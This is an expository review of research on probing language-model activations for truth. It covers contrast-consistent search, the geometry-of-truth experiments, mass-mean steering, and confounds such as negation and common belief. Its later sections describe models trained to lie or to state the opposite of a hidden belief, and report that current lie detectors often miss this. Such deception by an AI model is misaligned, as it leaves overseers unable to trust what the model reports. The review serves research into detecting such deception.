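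Other experiments support the claim that activations can contain a correct answer that the output lacks. Burns and colleagues gave DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, film reviews introduced by a sentence that called them positive or negative. At the final token, after the review, the model's output indicated whether the introduction was right with only 71.6 per cent accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7 per cent. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes models that researchers had trained to give false answers in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers, including some trained without labels, still recovered the truth in those contexts.

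So CCS readings can differ from the model's output, which means CCS doesn't just copy it. This difference doesn't favour belief over seeming, because people can also say things that neither seem true to them nor match their beliefs. It also doesn't rule out that CCS finds a correlate of truth that the model computes in its earlier layers and doesn't use when it answers.

### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

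Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any feature that a question either has or lacks, such as having an even number of letters. Write $f(q_i) = 1$ if question $i$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

$$p_i^+ = f(q_i), \qquad p_i^- = 1 - f(q_i)$$

The probabilities are (1, 0) for a question with an even number of letters and (0, 1) for any other question. Both pairs give a loss of zero, the lowest possible, even though the probe's answers don't depend on whether cats are mammals.

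A second theorem covers probes that are not perfectly confident. Suppose a probe gives the pair (0.8, 0.3), so it answers "Yes", and we would like it to answer "No". We can flip the pair by replacing each probability with one minus itself, which gives (0.2, 0.7). The new pair is as far from summing to one as the old one. With Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, the total would still change from 0.10 to 0.05, but only because that loss depends on how close the probabilities are to 0 and not on how close they are to 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the minimum over $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which gives both pairs a total loss of 0.05. By choosing which pairs to flip, we can therefore turn any probe into one that gives any answers we like, without changing its loss.

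The theorems leave open whether a linear probe can compute these answers from a model's activations, and whether training would find such a probe. The letter-counting probe's output must be high for "Yes" after a question with an even number of letters and for "No" after one with an odd number, and low for the other two combinations. No weighted sum can produce this pattern from one direction that represents whether the number is even and another that represents whether the answer is "Yes". The model would need a third direction for the combination, and computing one for letter counts would presumably be of little use.

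But truth in a contrast pair has the same structure. "Yes" is true if cats are mammals, and "No" is true if they are not. If CCS can find truth in a linear direction, the model must already combine a fact about the question with the answer that follows it. The model may also combine other facts with the answer in this way, and if it does, the loss does not favor truth over the resulting features.

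### Distracting words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to prompts. In one experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They ended half of the pairs with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, so the word contained no information about the right answer.

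Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified with perfect accuracy which word the researchers had added, while others, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not. The researchers also tried two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means clustering sorts data into groups of nearby points. Both also identified the added word.

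Few real datasets contain anything like this, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. CCS predicted Alice's opinion well and the review's actual sentiment badly. Her opinion interfered less with CCS on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, but CCS often found it there too once the prompt repeated it several times.

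Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction might track whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match, which is a simpler explanation than the probe having found Alice's beliefs. The words match if, for example, Alice "thinks it is positive" and the text ends in "positive". A direction for likely text might also explain the result, because agreement with Alice is the more likely continuation when the prompt includes the statement that everyone copies her.

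A third experiment makes word-matching a less plausible explanation. The prompt to Chinchilla contained examples in which Alice, described as an anti-capitalist, refused to say that a passage was about a company. It ended with a new passage and a choice of two topics, but gave no opinion about that passage. When the new passage was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the correct topic, as did CCS on T5-FLAN-XXL. The effect was therefore much less general than that of adding a word or stating an opinion.

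These experiments show that CCS can find a distraction and still have a low loss, though they don't show that this happens in every dataset. Whether CCS finds a distraction can depend on its random starting weights. A researcher with only unlabelled data and no idea what the distraction might be couldn't tell from the loss that CCS had found one.

### How much work does consistency do?

Burns and colleagues' own results suggested that the consistency condition mattered little. PCA, which does not use the idea that probabilities should sum to one, scored 70.1 per cent when applied to the difference between the two activations in each pair, against 71.2 for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues later found that the two methods gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Both methods' accuracy seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs. If two texts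 differ in little except which one is true, the largest difference between their activations will often be related to truth.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each of the two CCS losses in turn. They used Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS worked well, with average accuracies from 87 to 100 per cent. With the confidence loss alone, accuracy was still between 81 and 100 per cent. With the consistency loss alone, it fell to between 60 and 70 per cent.

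A direction can have a low consistency loss without distinguishing anything. If activations hardly vary along a direction, both texts in a pair might get a reading of 0.1. The probe then assigns each text a probability of about 0.525 of being true. These probabilities are inconsistent, but the consistency loss is only 0.0025. The confidence loss corrects for this by favouring directions along which activations vary a lot, but those directions may encode whatever is most prominent in the data.

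Schouten and Bloem's repair is to measure consistency relative to the amount of variation. One version of their method looks for the weights $w$ that make this ratio as small as possible:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i \big(w \cdot \tilde h_i^+ + w \cdot \tilde h_i^-\big)^2}{\sum_i \big[(w \cdot \tilde h_i^+)^2 + (w \cdot \tilde h_i^-)^2\big]}$$

The ratio is 0 if the readings in every pair cancel, as 3 and −3 do, and 2 if they are equal, as 0.1 and 0.1 are. A computer can solve for the best direction exactly, so the result no longer depends on random starting weights. A similar version subtracts one quantity from the other instead of dividing. Both versions were about as accurate as CCS on datasets where CCS was reliable.

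The method also produces other directions, each with its own score. If only one score stands out, the pairs probably isolate a single contrast. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two scores stood out. In one COPA question, a bar closed, and the possible causes are that it was crowded or that it was 3 AM. CCS usually did little better than chance on this dataset, and the subtracting version showed why. Its top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, while its second direction predicted the correct answer 70 per cent of the time. This distraction was already in the dataset, unlike the one Farquhar and colleagues added deliberately. Schouten and Bloem recognised it by reading the examples with the most extreme values along the top direction, and they needed the correct answers to see that the second direction tracked truth better. Their method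 can therefore reveal that a dataset contains several contrasts, but it can't determine which of them is truth.

They also describe two earlier repairs. Belrose and colleagues (2024) required paraphrases to get similar readings and made it possible to use labels. Laurito and colleagues (2024) grouped similar activations and standardised each group separately to reduce the influence of prominent features. Either repair could remove some distractions. But paraphrasing a question wouldn't change Alice's opinion of it, so a direction for her opinion could meet the paraphrase requirement as easily as a direction for the model's own opinion.

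### Twenty directions that work

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained 20 probes in sequence, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92 per cent for the first probe to 91 per cent for the second. Even probes with random weights reached about 75 per cent on some easy datasets, partly because whichever end of the direction gives the better score is taken as "true".

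Burns replied that these might be 20 ways of finding the same thing. Suppose a toy model has three numbers per activation, with (1, 1, 1) for every true statement and (−1, −1, −1) for every false one. The directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles to each other, and each separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly. Since they classify every statement the same way, there is no reason to say that they encode different features. Roger found that removing only the mass-mean probe's direction reduced the accuracy of later probes to chance, which fits Burns's view. To show that a model has several truth-like features, one would need statements that the directions classify differently.

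Roger's finding about loss is more damaging to the argument for CCS. On new questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, which is the loss from assigning every text a probability of 0.4. The probes often treated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, though the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ could still give the right answer. Burns replied that he cares more about accuracy than loss, and that a method without labels can always include the new questions in its training data. This is a fair defence of CCS as a way to sort answers. But if a probe's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" don't sum to one on new questions, we can't use their consistency as evidence that it has found the model's beliefs.

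### From consistency to belief

If a probe did give consistent probabilities on new questions, the argument that it had found a belief would rely on a norm of rational credence, or degree of belief. For example, if you are 80 per cent confident that it will rain, you should be 20 per cent confident that it won't.

People's confidence in a claim and in its negation should add up to 100 per cent, but often doesn't. Before she thinks it through, a juror might be 70 per cent confident that a defendant is guilty and 40 per cent confident that he is innocent. Her credences are incoherent, but we would still say she has beliefs about the case. A model's beliefs could be incoherent too, so a direction could fail the negation test and still be a belief direction.

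Passing the test proves even less, because the probabilities come from the probe, which CCS has trained to make them sum to one, and they need not be credences that the model holds. Doubling the probe's weights and constant would push every probability closer to 0 or 1 without changing the direction or the model. Some correlates of truth also pass. For example, if "Yes" and "No" are the only plausible continuations of a question, their probabilities as text sum to roughly one. The test does exclude features that stay the same across a pair, such as the question's length or topic, unless the model combines them with the answer.

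Seemings can conflict, which might still suggest that the test would exclude them. The paradox of the heap is an example. Its first premise is that ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and its second is that taking one grain away from a heap leaves a heap. Applying the second premise enough times leads to the conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. To many people, both premises seem true and the conclusion seems false.

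Suppose a direction encodes how these statements seem, and a probe gives 0.95 to each premise, $A$ and $B$, and 0.05 to the conclusion, $C$. Because the premises together entail the conclusion, coherent probabilities must satisfy

$$P(C) \geq P(A) + P(B) - 1 = 0.9$$

The probe's 0.05 is far too low. But CCS compares each of the three statements only with its own negation, so it doesn't detect the conflict between the seemings. If the negations get 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95, the consistency loss is zero and the total loss for each pair is only 0.0025.

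The test would exclude seemings only if a statement and its negation often both seemed true. That may happen with a sentence like "This sentence is false". It hardly ever happens with questions such as whether cats are mammals, and Burns and colleagues restrict the method to questions with clear-cut answers. On such questions, a person's seemings are as consistent under negation as her beliefs.

A stronger test could check entailments as well as negations. A rational subject's considered credences should satisfy the inequality above, but her seemings need not, so the heap example could in principle distinguish them. Such coherence is a plausible condition on belief, but it doesn't show whose beliefs a direction encodes. Farquhar and colleagues expect that language models can simulate other people's beliefs. If Alice's opinions are coherent, a direction that tracks them will pass any coherence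 test that the model's own beliefs would pass.

Burns recognised the problem. He guessed that current language models represent roughly what a human would say is true, and perhaps have nothing closer to beliefs of their own. He hoped that any model would have only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

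Burns suggested distinguishing a future model's own beliefs from human opinion by using questions that the model can answer but no human can. On these questions, a direction for human opinion should give readings near the middle, while a direction for the model's beliefs should give confident ones. However, a model that can simulate a human could also simulate an expert who knows more than any human, and a direction for that expert's opinions would also give confident readings.

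## What did the geometry-of-truth experiments show?

The loss in contrast-consistent search can't distinguish truth from other features that divide a contrast pair. Marks and Tegmark instead used labelled statements, and asked whether a direction that separates true from false statements on one subject also does so on others, and whether the model uses it. They studied LLaMA-13B in the first version of their paper, in 2023. In a 2024 revision, they switched to LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and concluded that sufficiently large language models linearly represent whether a factual statement is true. Their evidence comes from plots of activations, probes tested on unfamiliar kinds of statement, and interventions. Later researchers have qualified the conclusion, often using the same datasets.

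### Statements that nobody would dispute

Most of the statements come from templates. "The city of [city] is in [country]" produced 1,496 of them, half true and half false, about cities with more than half a million people. Many of these cities are in China. If Marks and Tegmark had chosen the false countries evenly from a list, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word. They therefore chose false countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements.

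A second template produced 354 statements about what Spanish words mean, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed the ambiguous ones. Two more templates compare numbers, one using "larger than", as in "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", and the other using "smaller than". Both use the 45 numbers from 51 to 99 that aren't multiples of ten, so each template produces 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements, one for each ordered pair.

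Other datasets add logical structure. Some insert "not" into the city and translation statements. Another joins two city statements in the form "It is the case both that … and that …". Each half is independently true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so that the whole statement is true half of the time. Marks and Tegmark also adapted three messier collections from other researchers, which contain claims such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable."

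The control dataset consists of 10,000 passages that LLaMA-13B generated, none of them factual statements like those in the other datasets. Each passage ends with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. A probe trained on these passages learns to separate likely text from unlikely text, and we can then test it on true and false statements.

The control is useful because the likelier statements in several of the datasets are not reliably the true ones. True statements about where cities are tend to be likelier than false ones, but negation reverses this. After "China is not a country in", LLaMA-13B's top prediction is "Asia", which makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is −0.63 for the negated city statements and −0.89 for the negated translation statements. In the number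 comparisons, LLaMA-13B rates the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" as likelier than the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

### Finding the right position by patching

Before looking for a direction, Marks and Tegmark had to find which activations carry the relevant information. They used activation patching, which is copying an activation from one run of a model into another and observing how the output changes.

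The researchers' prompt gave a few statements about cities, each followed by "This statement is:" and the label TRUE or FALSE. It ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", leaving the model to supply the label. A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", so the right label was TRUE. The researchers ran the Chicago prompt many times. Each time, they replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the matching activation from the Toronto prompt, and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted from FALSE towards TRUE.

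Most replacements made little difference. Replacing the activation at the city's name had a large effect in the early layers, as expected, because that is the only word that differs. Replacing it at the last token had a large effect in the late layers, where the model is about to produce the label. Between these, replacing the activations around the full stop at the end of the statement also had a large effect. By that point the model has apparently combined the city with the country and stored the result for later use in producing the label.

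A patch replaces the whole activation (5,120 numbers in a 13B model), so this experiment can show the position where information is stored but not the direction that encodes it. The copied activation could contain the information that the statement is true, or just that the city and the country go together. The position also varies between models. LLaMA-2-7B and 13B both stored information about the statement at its full stop, while LLaMA-2-70B did so for statements about cities but not for translations.

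### What the plots show

For the plots, the researchers used bare statements, without asking for a judgement about them. They plotted each statement's activations along the two directions of greatest variation, which principal component analysis finds without using the truth labels. True and false statements formed separate clouds in most of the simple datasets. Truth, or something correlated with it, is therefore one of the main differences between these activations.

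The plots also show differences other than truth. In Marks and Tegmark's interactive plots for LLaMA-13B, the "larger than" statements vary along a second axis that seems to track how far apart the two numbers are. In the plot of conjunctions, a small separate cluster contains the statements whose two halves name the same country. In a dataset about companies, the top two directions mostly encoded which of three templates a sentence came from, and true and false statements were hard to tell apart until the researchers plotted them on the axes from the city dataset.

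When "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were plotted together, true statements separated from false ones in both datasets in LLaMA-2-13B, but in opposite directions. One explanation is that the model represents whether the first number is bigger than the second. When it is, the "larger than" statement is true and the "smaller than" statement is false, so a direction tracking this would point towards truth in one dataset and away from it in the other. In LLaMA-2-70B the two datasets separated along a common direction, which this explanation can't account for.

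Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features of a text, medium-sized models represent features such as a close association between a city and a country, and larger models also represent more abstract features, possibly including truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) later examined a related hypothesis, that a probe's success with negated statements depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe.

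The directions also change across the layers of a single model, much as they do with scale. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false city statements is opposite to the one for their negations. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and eventually they line up. Marks and Tegmark favor the explanation that the model represents truth alongside another feature, such as close association, which correlates positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others.

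A toy example shows how this could work. Let the first number in an activation measure association and the second measure truth. Going from a false to a true affirmative statement raises both, say by (1, 1). In negated statements the closely associated pairs are the false ones, so the change is (−1, 1). These two directions are at right angles:

$$(1, 1) \cdot (-1, 1) = -1 + 1 = 0$$

In an early layer that represents only association, the changes would be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are opposite. In a later layer where truth is more prominent, they might be (1, 3) and (−1, 3), only 37 degrees apart. Marks and Tegmark saw the same order. Poulis and colleagues later found that the reversal on negated statements also disappears in the middle layers of a newer model. But the pattern doesn't prove that the second feature is truth, or that all true statements share it.

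### Mass-mean probing

Researchers usually fit a linear probe's weights to labels with logistic regression. When a direction can perfectly separate true statements from false ones, logistic regression finds the direction that leaves the widest margin between them. Marks and Tegmark noticed that the model may represent truth along a different direction, so they proposed the mass-mean probe as an alternative.

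Suppose that two true statements have the activations (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two false ones have (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (2, 1) for the true statements and (0, 1) for the false ones, so the mass-mean direction is

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}} = (2, 1) - (0, 1) = (2, 0)$$

Suppose a second feature, such as being about Europe, adds (2, 2) to an activation whether or not the statement is true. The false statement (−1, 0) becomes (1, 2), and the true statement (1, 0) becomes (3, 2). With the second feature held fixed, a true statement still differs from a false one by (2, 0), which is the mass-mean probe's direction.

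The widest-margin separator has weights (1, −1), so it gives both true statements a reading of 1 and both false ones a reading of −1. It tilts away from (2, 0) so that the second feature has no effect, since (1, −1) · (2, 2) = 0. It classifies better than the mass-mean probe, which gives the true statement (1, 0) and the false statement (1, 2) the same reading.

But the widest-margin probe's direction is worse for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the false activation (−1, 0) gives (1, 0), the activation of its true counterpart. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (0, −1). The probe labels this activation true, but no statement in the example has an activation like it. Since (1, −1) = (2, 0) − ½(2, 2), adding it moves the activation from false to true but also subtracts half of the second feature.

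Marks and Tegmark's remedy for classification is to correct for the way activations vary within each group. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each group's own average, the corrected probe is

$$p = \sigma\big(\theta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} h\big)$$

where $h$ is an activation minus the dataset's average. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, this gives the same direction as logistic regression does on average. They used the corrected version to classify new statements from the dataset on which they had trained the probe, and the plain direction $\theta$ for transfer and steering.

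In the toy example, $\Sigma$ has a 1 in all four places and no inverse, so we first add a small number $\lambda$ to its diagonal. The corrected direction is then proportional to

$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta \;\propto\; (1 + \lambda,\; -1)$$

The two kinds of probe are the ends of a continuous range. As $\lambda$ grows from near zero to very large values, the −1 matters less and the direction shifts from nearly the widest-margin direction, (1, −1), to nearly that of $\theta$.

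The method returns a direction whatever the labels are, because any two groups of labelled texts have averages. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses it for grammaticality and cites others who have used it for sentence plausibility and political orientation. Further tests are therefore needed to show whether a mass-mean direction has anything to do with truth.

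### Transfer to other subjects

One test is to train a probe on one dataset and try it on another. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on number comparisons also worked on Spanish translations, for every method they tried. Information about the sizes of numbers shouldn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so this is fairly strong evidence that the model represents something common to both kinds of statement.

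The methods differed more in accuracy when the researchers trained them on the city statements and their negations. Average accuracy across the test datasets was 73 per cent for logistic regression, 84 for contrast-consistent search and 86 for mass-mean probing. The revised paper makes the weaker claim that mass-mean probes generalise about as well as the others. Wording doesn't explain transfer from these statements either. Trained on the same statements, Garg's wording classifier scored 0.50 on negated translations, while the published probes scored between 0.96 and 0.99.

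Transfer also failed in ways that fit the plots. Garg's audit includes the published accuracies for probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", which were 0.07 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 for LLaMA-2-70B. The 13B probe was almost always wrong, as expected if the two datasets separate in opposite directions. The 70B probe was little better than guessing, although the plot shows a common direction. Plotting both datasets together can show an axis that they share, but training a probe on "larger than" alone does not favor that axis over a feature that works equally well for that dataset. The 70B result is therefore evidence that a common direction exists and that training on a narrow dataset can fail to find it.

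### Does the model use the direction?

To test whether the model uses the direction that a probe finds, Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2-13B. The prompt gave labelled examples and then a new statement about a Spanish word, such as one saying that "uno" means "floor", followed by "This statement is:". They added the candidate direction for false statements and subtracted it for true ones, changing the activations around the new statement's full stop in layers 8 to 14, which they had picked out by patching. They had derived the directions from statements about cities, given without examples or a request for a verdict.

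To compare directions, the revision uses the normalized indirect effect. Let $D$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. Without steering, this average is $D_F$ for false statements and $D_T$ for true ones. If steering changes the average for false statements to $D_F^*$, the effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_F^* - D_F}{D_T - D_F}$$

In the 2023 experiments, $D_F$ was −0.45 and $D_T$ was 0.55, a gap of 1. An intervention that raised the false statements from −0.45 to 0.05 would close half the gap, so its effect would be 0.5. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing on average, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. When the researchers steer true statements towards false, they use the same formula with $T$ and $F$ swapped.

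| Where the direction came from | False statements pushed towards true | True statements pushed towards false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The mass-mean direction had nearly the largest effect one could hope for. The calculation is also easy to repeat. Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.88 and 0.98 in *MURANO*, a paper presenting software for such experiments.

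Logistic regression did much worse, as we would expect from the toy example. Some of the difference may be due to the strength of the intervention. In the 2023 experiments, which steered at a single layer, Marks and Tegmark tried many strengths and reported the best. The logistic regression direction raised $D$ for false statements to 0.39, nearly as high as the 0.43 of the mass-mean direction, but it took 47 times the standard step, compared with 15 times for the mass-mean direction. Extra strength didn't help as much with true statements, where logistic regression lowered $D$ to −0.18, compared with −0.79 for the mass-mean direction.

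Two of the 2023 results make simpler explanations less likely. If the direction just encouraged the model to write TRUE, adding it over another statement in the prompt should also have had an effect, but it had none. Directions from city statements alone were also less effective than directions from city statements and their negations together. For mass-mean probing, $D$ for false statements rose to 0.25 with city statements alone and to 0.43 with the negations included. This fits the idea of a second feature that negation reverses. In the earlier toy example, the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1) add up to (0, 2), so association cancels out and only truth is left.

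Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied $\lambda$ to test the range of directions between the two kinds of probe on three newer models. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. One of their two concepts was whether a review is positive, so the advantage of the mass-mean direction is a general fact about steering and is not specific to truth.

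A direction that transfers widely may have little influence on the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found both general and subject-specific truth directions in newer models. Steering along the specific directions made correct answers more likely relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general one made performance slightly worse. Marks and Tegmark's direction both transferred from cities to translations and influenced the model there, but both subjects involve simple factual recall.

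The intervention's success is also measured narrowly, by which of two labels the model writes next. An effect of 0.85 on the label doesn't show whether the model would also translate "uno" as "floor", as it should if it had come to believe the statement.

### Likely text and common belief

Likelihood can't explain the accuracy of probes trained on true and false statements. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did clearly better than chance on the city statements, where true sentences are usually likelier, but they did poorly overall. They did especially poorly on datasets where likelihood is unrelated to truth or goes against it, such as the number comparisons and the negations. The probes trained on true and false statements often did well on those datasets.

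The steering results are more awkward, because the direction from likely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, both larger than those of the logistic regression direction from true and false statements. These figures don't fit Marks and Tegmark's 2023 description of the effects of directions from likely text as small and inconsistent.

One possible reason is that the test statements were affirmative translations. The true statement is presumably also the likelier text, so pushing the model towards "likely" should often produce the same label as pushing it towards "true". Negated translations would be a better test, because a push towards "likely" would favour TRUE much less there. Another possibility is that the two directions overlap, because the model may represent a passage with an improbable last word in a similar way to one with a false ending. On either explanation, likelihood may affect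 the model's verdict even though it isn't what the best probes detect.

Marks and Tegmark argue that if the models have no truth direction, some other feature must correlate with truth in all of their datasets and also influence how the models label statements. They think this is unlikely, but concede that their statements can't rule out "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Common belief easily meets the first requirement. The negated datasets are useful for distinguishing truth from likelihood, but not from common belief, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses whether people accept it as well as whether it is true.

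## Do the probes read truth or something that goes with it?

Marks and Tegmark conceded that their direction might track what people commonly believe instead of what is true. A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann had argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that this problem affects every probe trained on labelled statements. They supported this with an experiment in which probes that had looked successful failed on statements containing the word "not".

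### The failure on negated statements

The experiment builds on work by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained small neural networks as probes on five of these subjects and tested them on the sixth. A probe that succeeds on a subject it wasn't trained on seems to detect something general.

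Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on LLaMA-30B, with an extra collection about capital cities, and the probes again did well. They then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. The ranges below cover the three layers they tried.

| Subject of the test statements | Accuracy on the original statements | Accuracy on negations, after training without negations | Accuracy on negations, after training with some negations |
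|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated fact the same label as the original, and its accuracy on the scientific facts would drop to about 18 per cent. The actual figures lie between 18 per cent and chance. The last column is more surprising, because those probes' training data included the original collection on the same subject and hundreds of negated statements about the other.

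Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each group were true, so it was mostly detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues subtract each group's average activation to prevent this. The subtraction leaves little difference between the groups for a linear probe to detect, but these figures come from a small non-linear network, which can detect other differences.

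These results show that particular probes failed, but it is less clear that the activations lack a representation of truth. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new non-linear probes on negated statements, and these did as well as probes for the original statements. Marks and Tegmark's linear probes also worked on negated statements once their training data included enough of them.

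### What a label can't distinguish

Levinstein and Herrmann make a conceptual argument that doesn't depend on negation. A probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can label only statements whose truth they can settle. They have to leave out claims such as "France is hexagonal" or that a minimum wage of $15 an hour would raise unemployment. The remaining true statements are also ones that somebody has checked and most informed people accept.

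A probe could therefore detect "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or "true or asserted in textbooks" and still score very well. It might even score better than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's set of scientific facts includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If that claim is labelled "true", a probe for common belief will match the label more reliably than a probe for truth.

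More data of the same kind won't help a probe distinguish truth from a feature that always has the same labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a case where a model's instructions always prescribe the true answer during training, so truth and "the prescribed answer" have identical labels. A probe trained on this data can fail when the two later diverge, even though another linear probe could still recover the truth from the same activations. Removing the labels doesn't help either, since Farquhar and colleagues' proof about arbitrary features applies to "commonly believed" as much as to any other yes-or-no feature.

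Researchers can still make progress by ruling out correlates one at a time. To rule one out, they need statements that are true but lack the correlate, or false but have it, and the model must have enough information to classify them correctly.

### Is it what people accept?

To separate truth from common acceptance, we need popular falsehoods and unpopular truths. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, could supply the falsehoods, but the wording of its answers is a clue to which are correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could pick out correct answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715, using only six features of the answers' wording, such as length and the number of negations. Negation mattered most, which makes sense, since the correct answer to a question about a myth is often that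 something does *not* happen.

A truth probe trained on TruthfulQA therefore has to beat 0.715 rather than 0.5. Namjoo and colleagues have released a smaller, cleaned version of 476 pairs, on which their classifier scores only 0.528. A more informative experiment would train a probe on uncontroversial statements and test it on misconceptions from the cleaned version.

In a related experiment, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) collected false statements that people of a given era would have endorsed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They matched these with false statements on the same topics that the same people would have rejected. They trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied it to activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

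Even when the model was playing a historical character, falsehoods that the character would have endorsed scored close to the matched falsehoods, so past acceptance did little to raise the scores. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the endorsed falsehoods scored 0.43 in models fine-tuned to play these characters, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted then and are true now. But 0.43 is still well above 0, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may detect something other than truth in plausible-sounding falsehoods.

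They also trained a probe to separate the endorsed falsehoods from the rejected ones, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, and even directions at right angles can give correlated readings, as in Burns's reply to Roger. The comparison of matched falsehoods is better evidence, but it doesn't test present-day acceptance, because hardly anyone now believes in the aether and most recent writing about it treats it as refuted.

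Little-known truths would provide the opposite test. If the direction encodes acceptance, an obscure truth should get a low or middling reading, even if the model can correctly answer a question about it. The researcher would need to check that it can, because *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that two-way probes have no category for statements about things absent from the training data, and confidently classify them as true or false. A high reading for an obscure truth might therefore be an accident, so the researcher would also need to test equally obscure falsehoods.

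A probe might also track whether one particular person accepts a statement, which is another possibility on Levinstein and Herrmann's list and resembles the problem with Alice's opinions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers given under the same character's prompt. The character a model is playing can evidently make a large difference to these probes' results.

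Lie detection has also remained difficult in other settings. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of a hidden belief, which their written reasoning revealed. The two detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, so Levinstein and Herrmann's claim that there is still no lie detector for language models holds three years later.

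### Is it what someone could check, or which words go together?

Checkability is the hardest correlate to remove. To separate "true" from "true and checkable", a researcher would need true statements that nobody can check, but then she couldn't label them. She could use facts that only she can check, such as the result of a coin toss in her office, but the model would have no information about them. This limit applies to labelled data in general, so better probes wouldn't remove it. However, it gives little reason to think that models use checkability, and a defender of truth directions can fairly ask why a model would represent it instead of something simpler.

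Close association between terms is much easier to test, because negating a statement reverses its truth but leaves the association unchanged. Many probes have failed this test, including Levinstein and Herrmann's, but probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements can pass it, which association alone can't explain. Another good test would be to swap the terms, since "Canada is a city in Toronto" is false but contains the same closely associated words as "Toronto is a city in Canada".

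### Is it resemblance to the training text?

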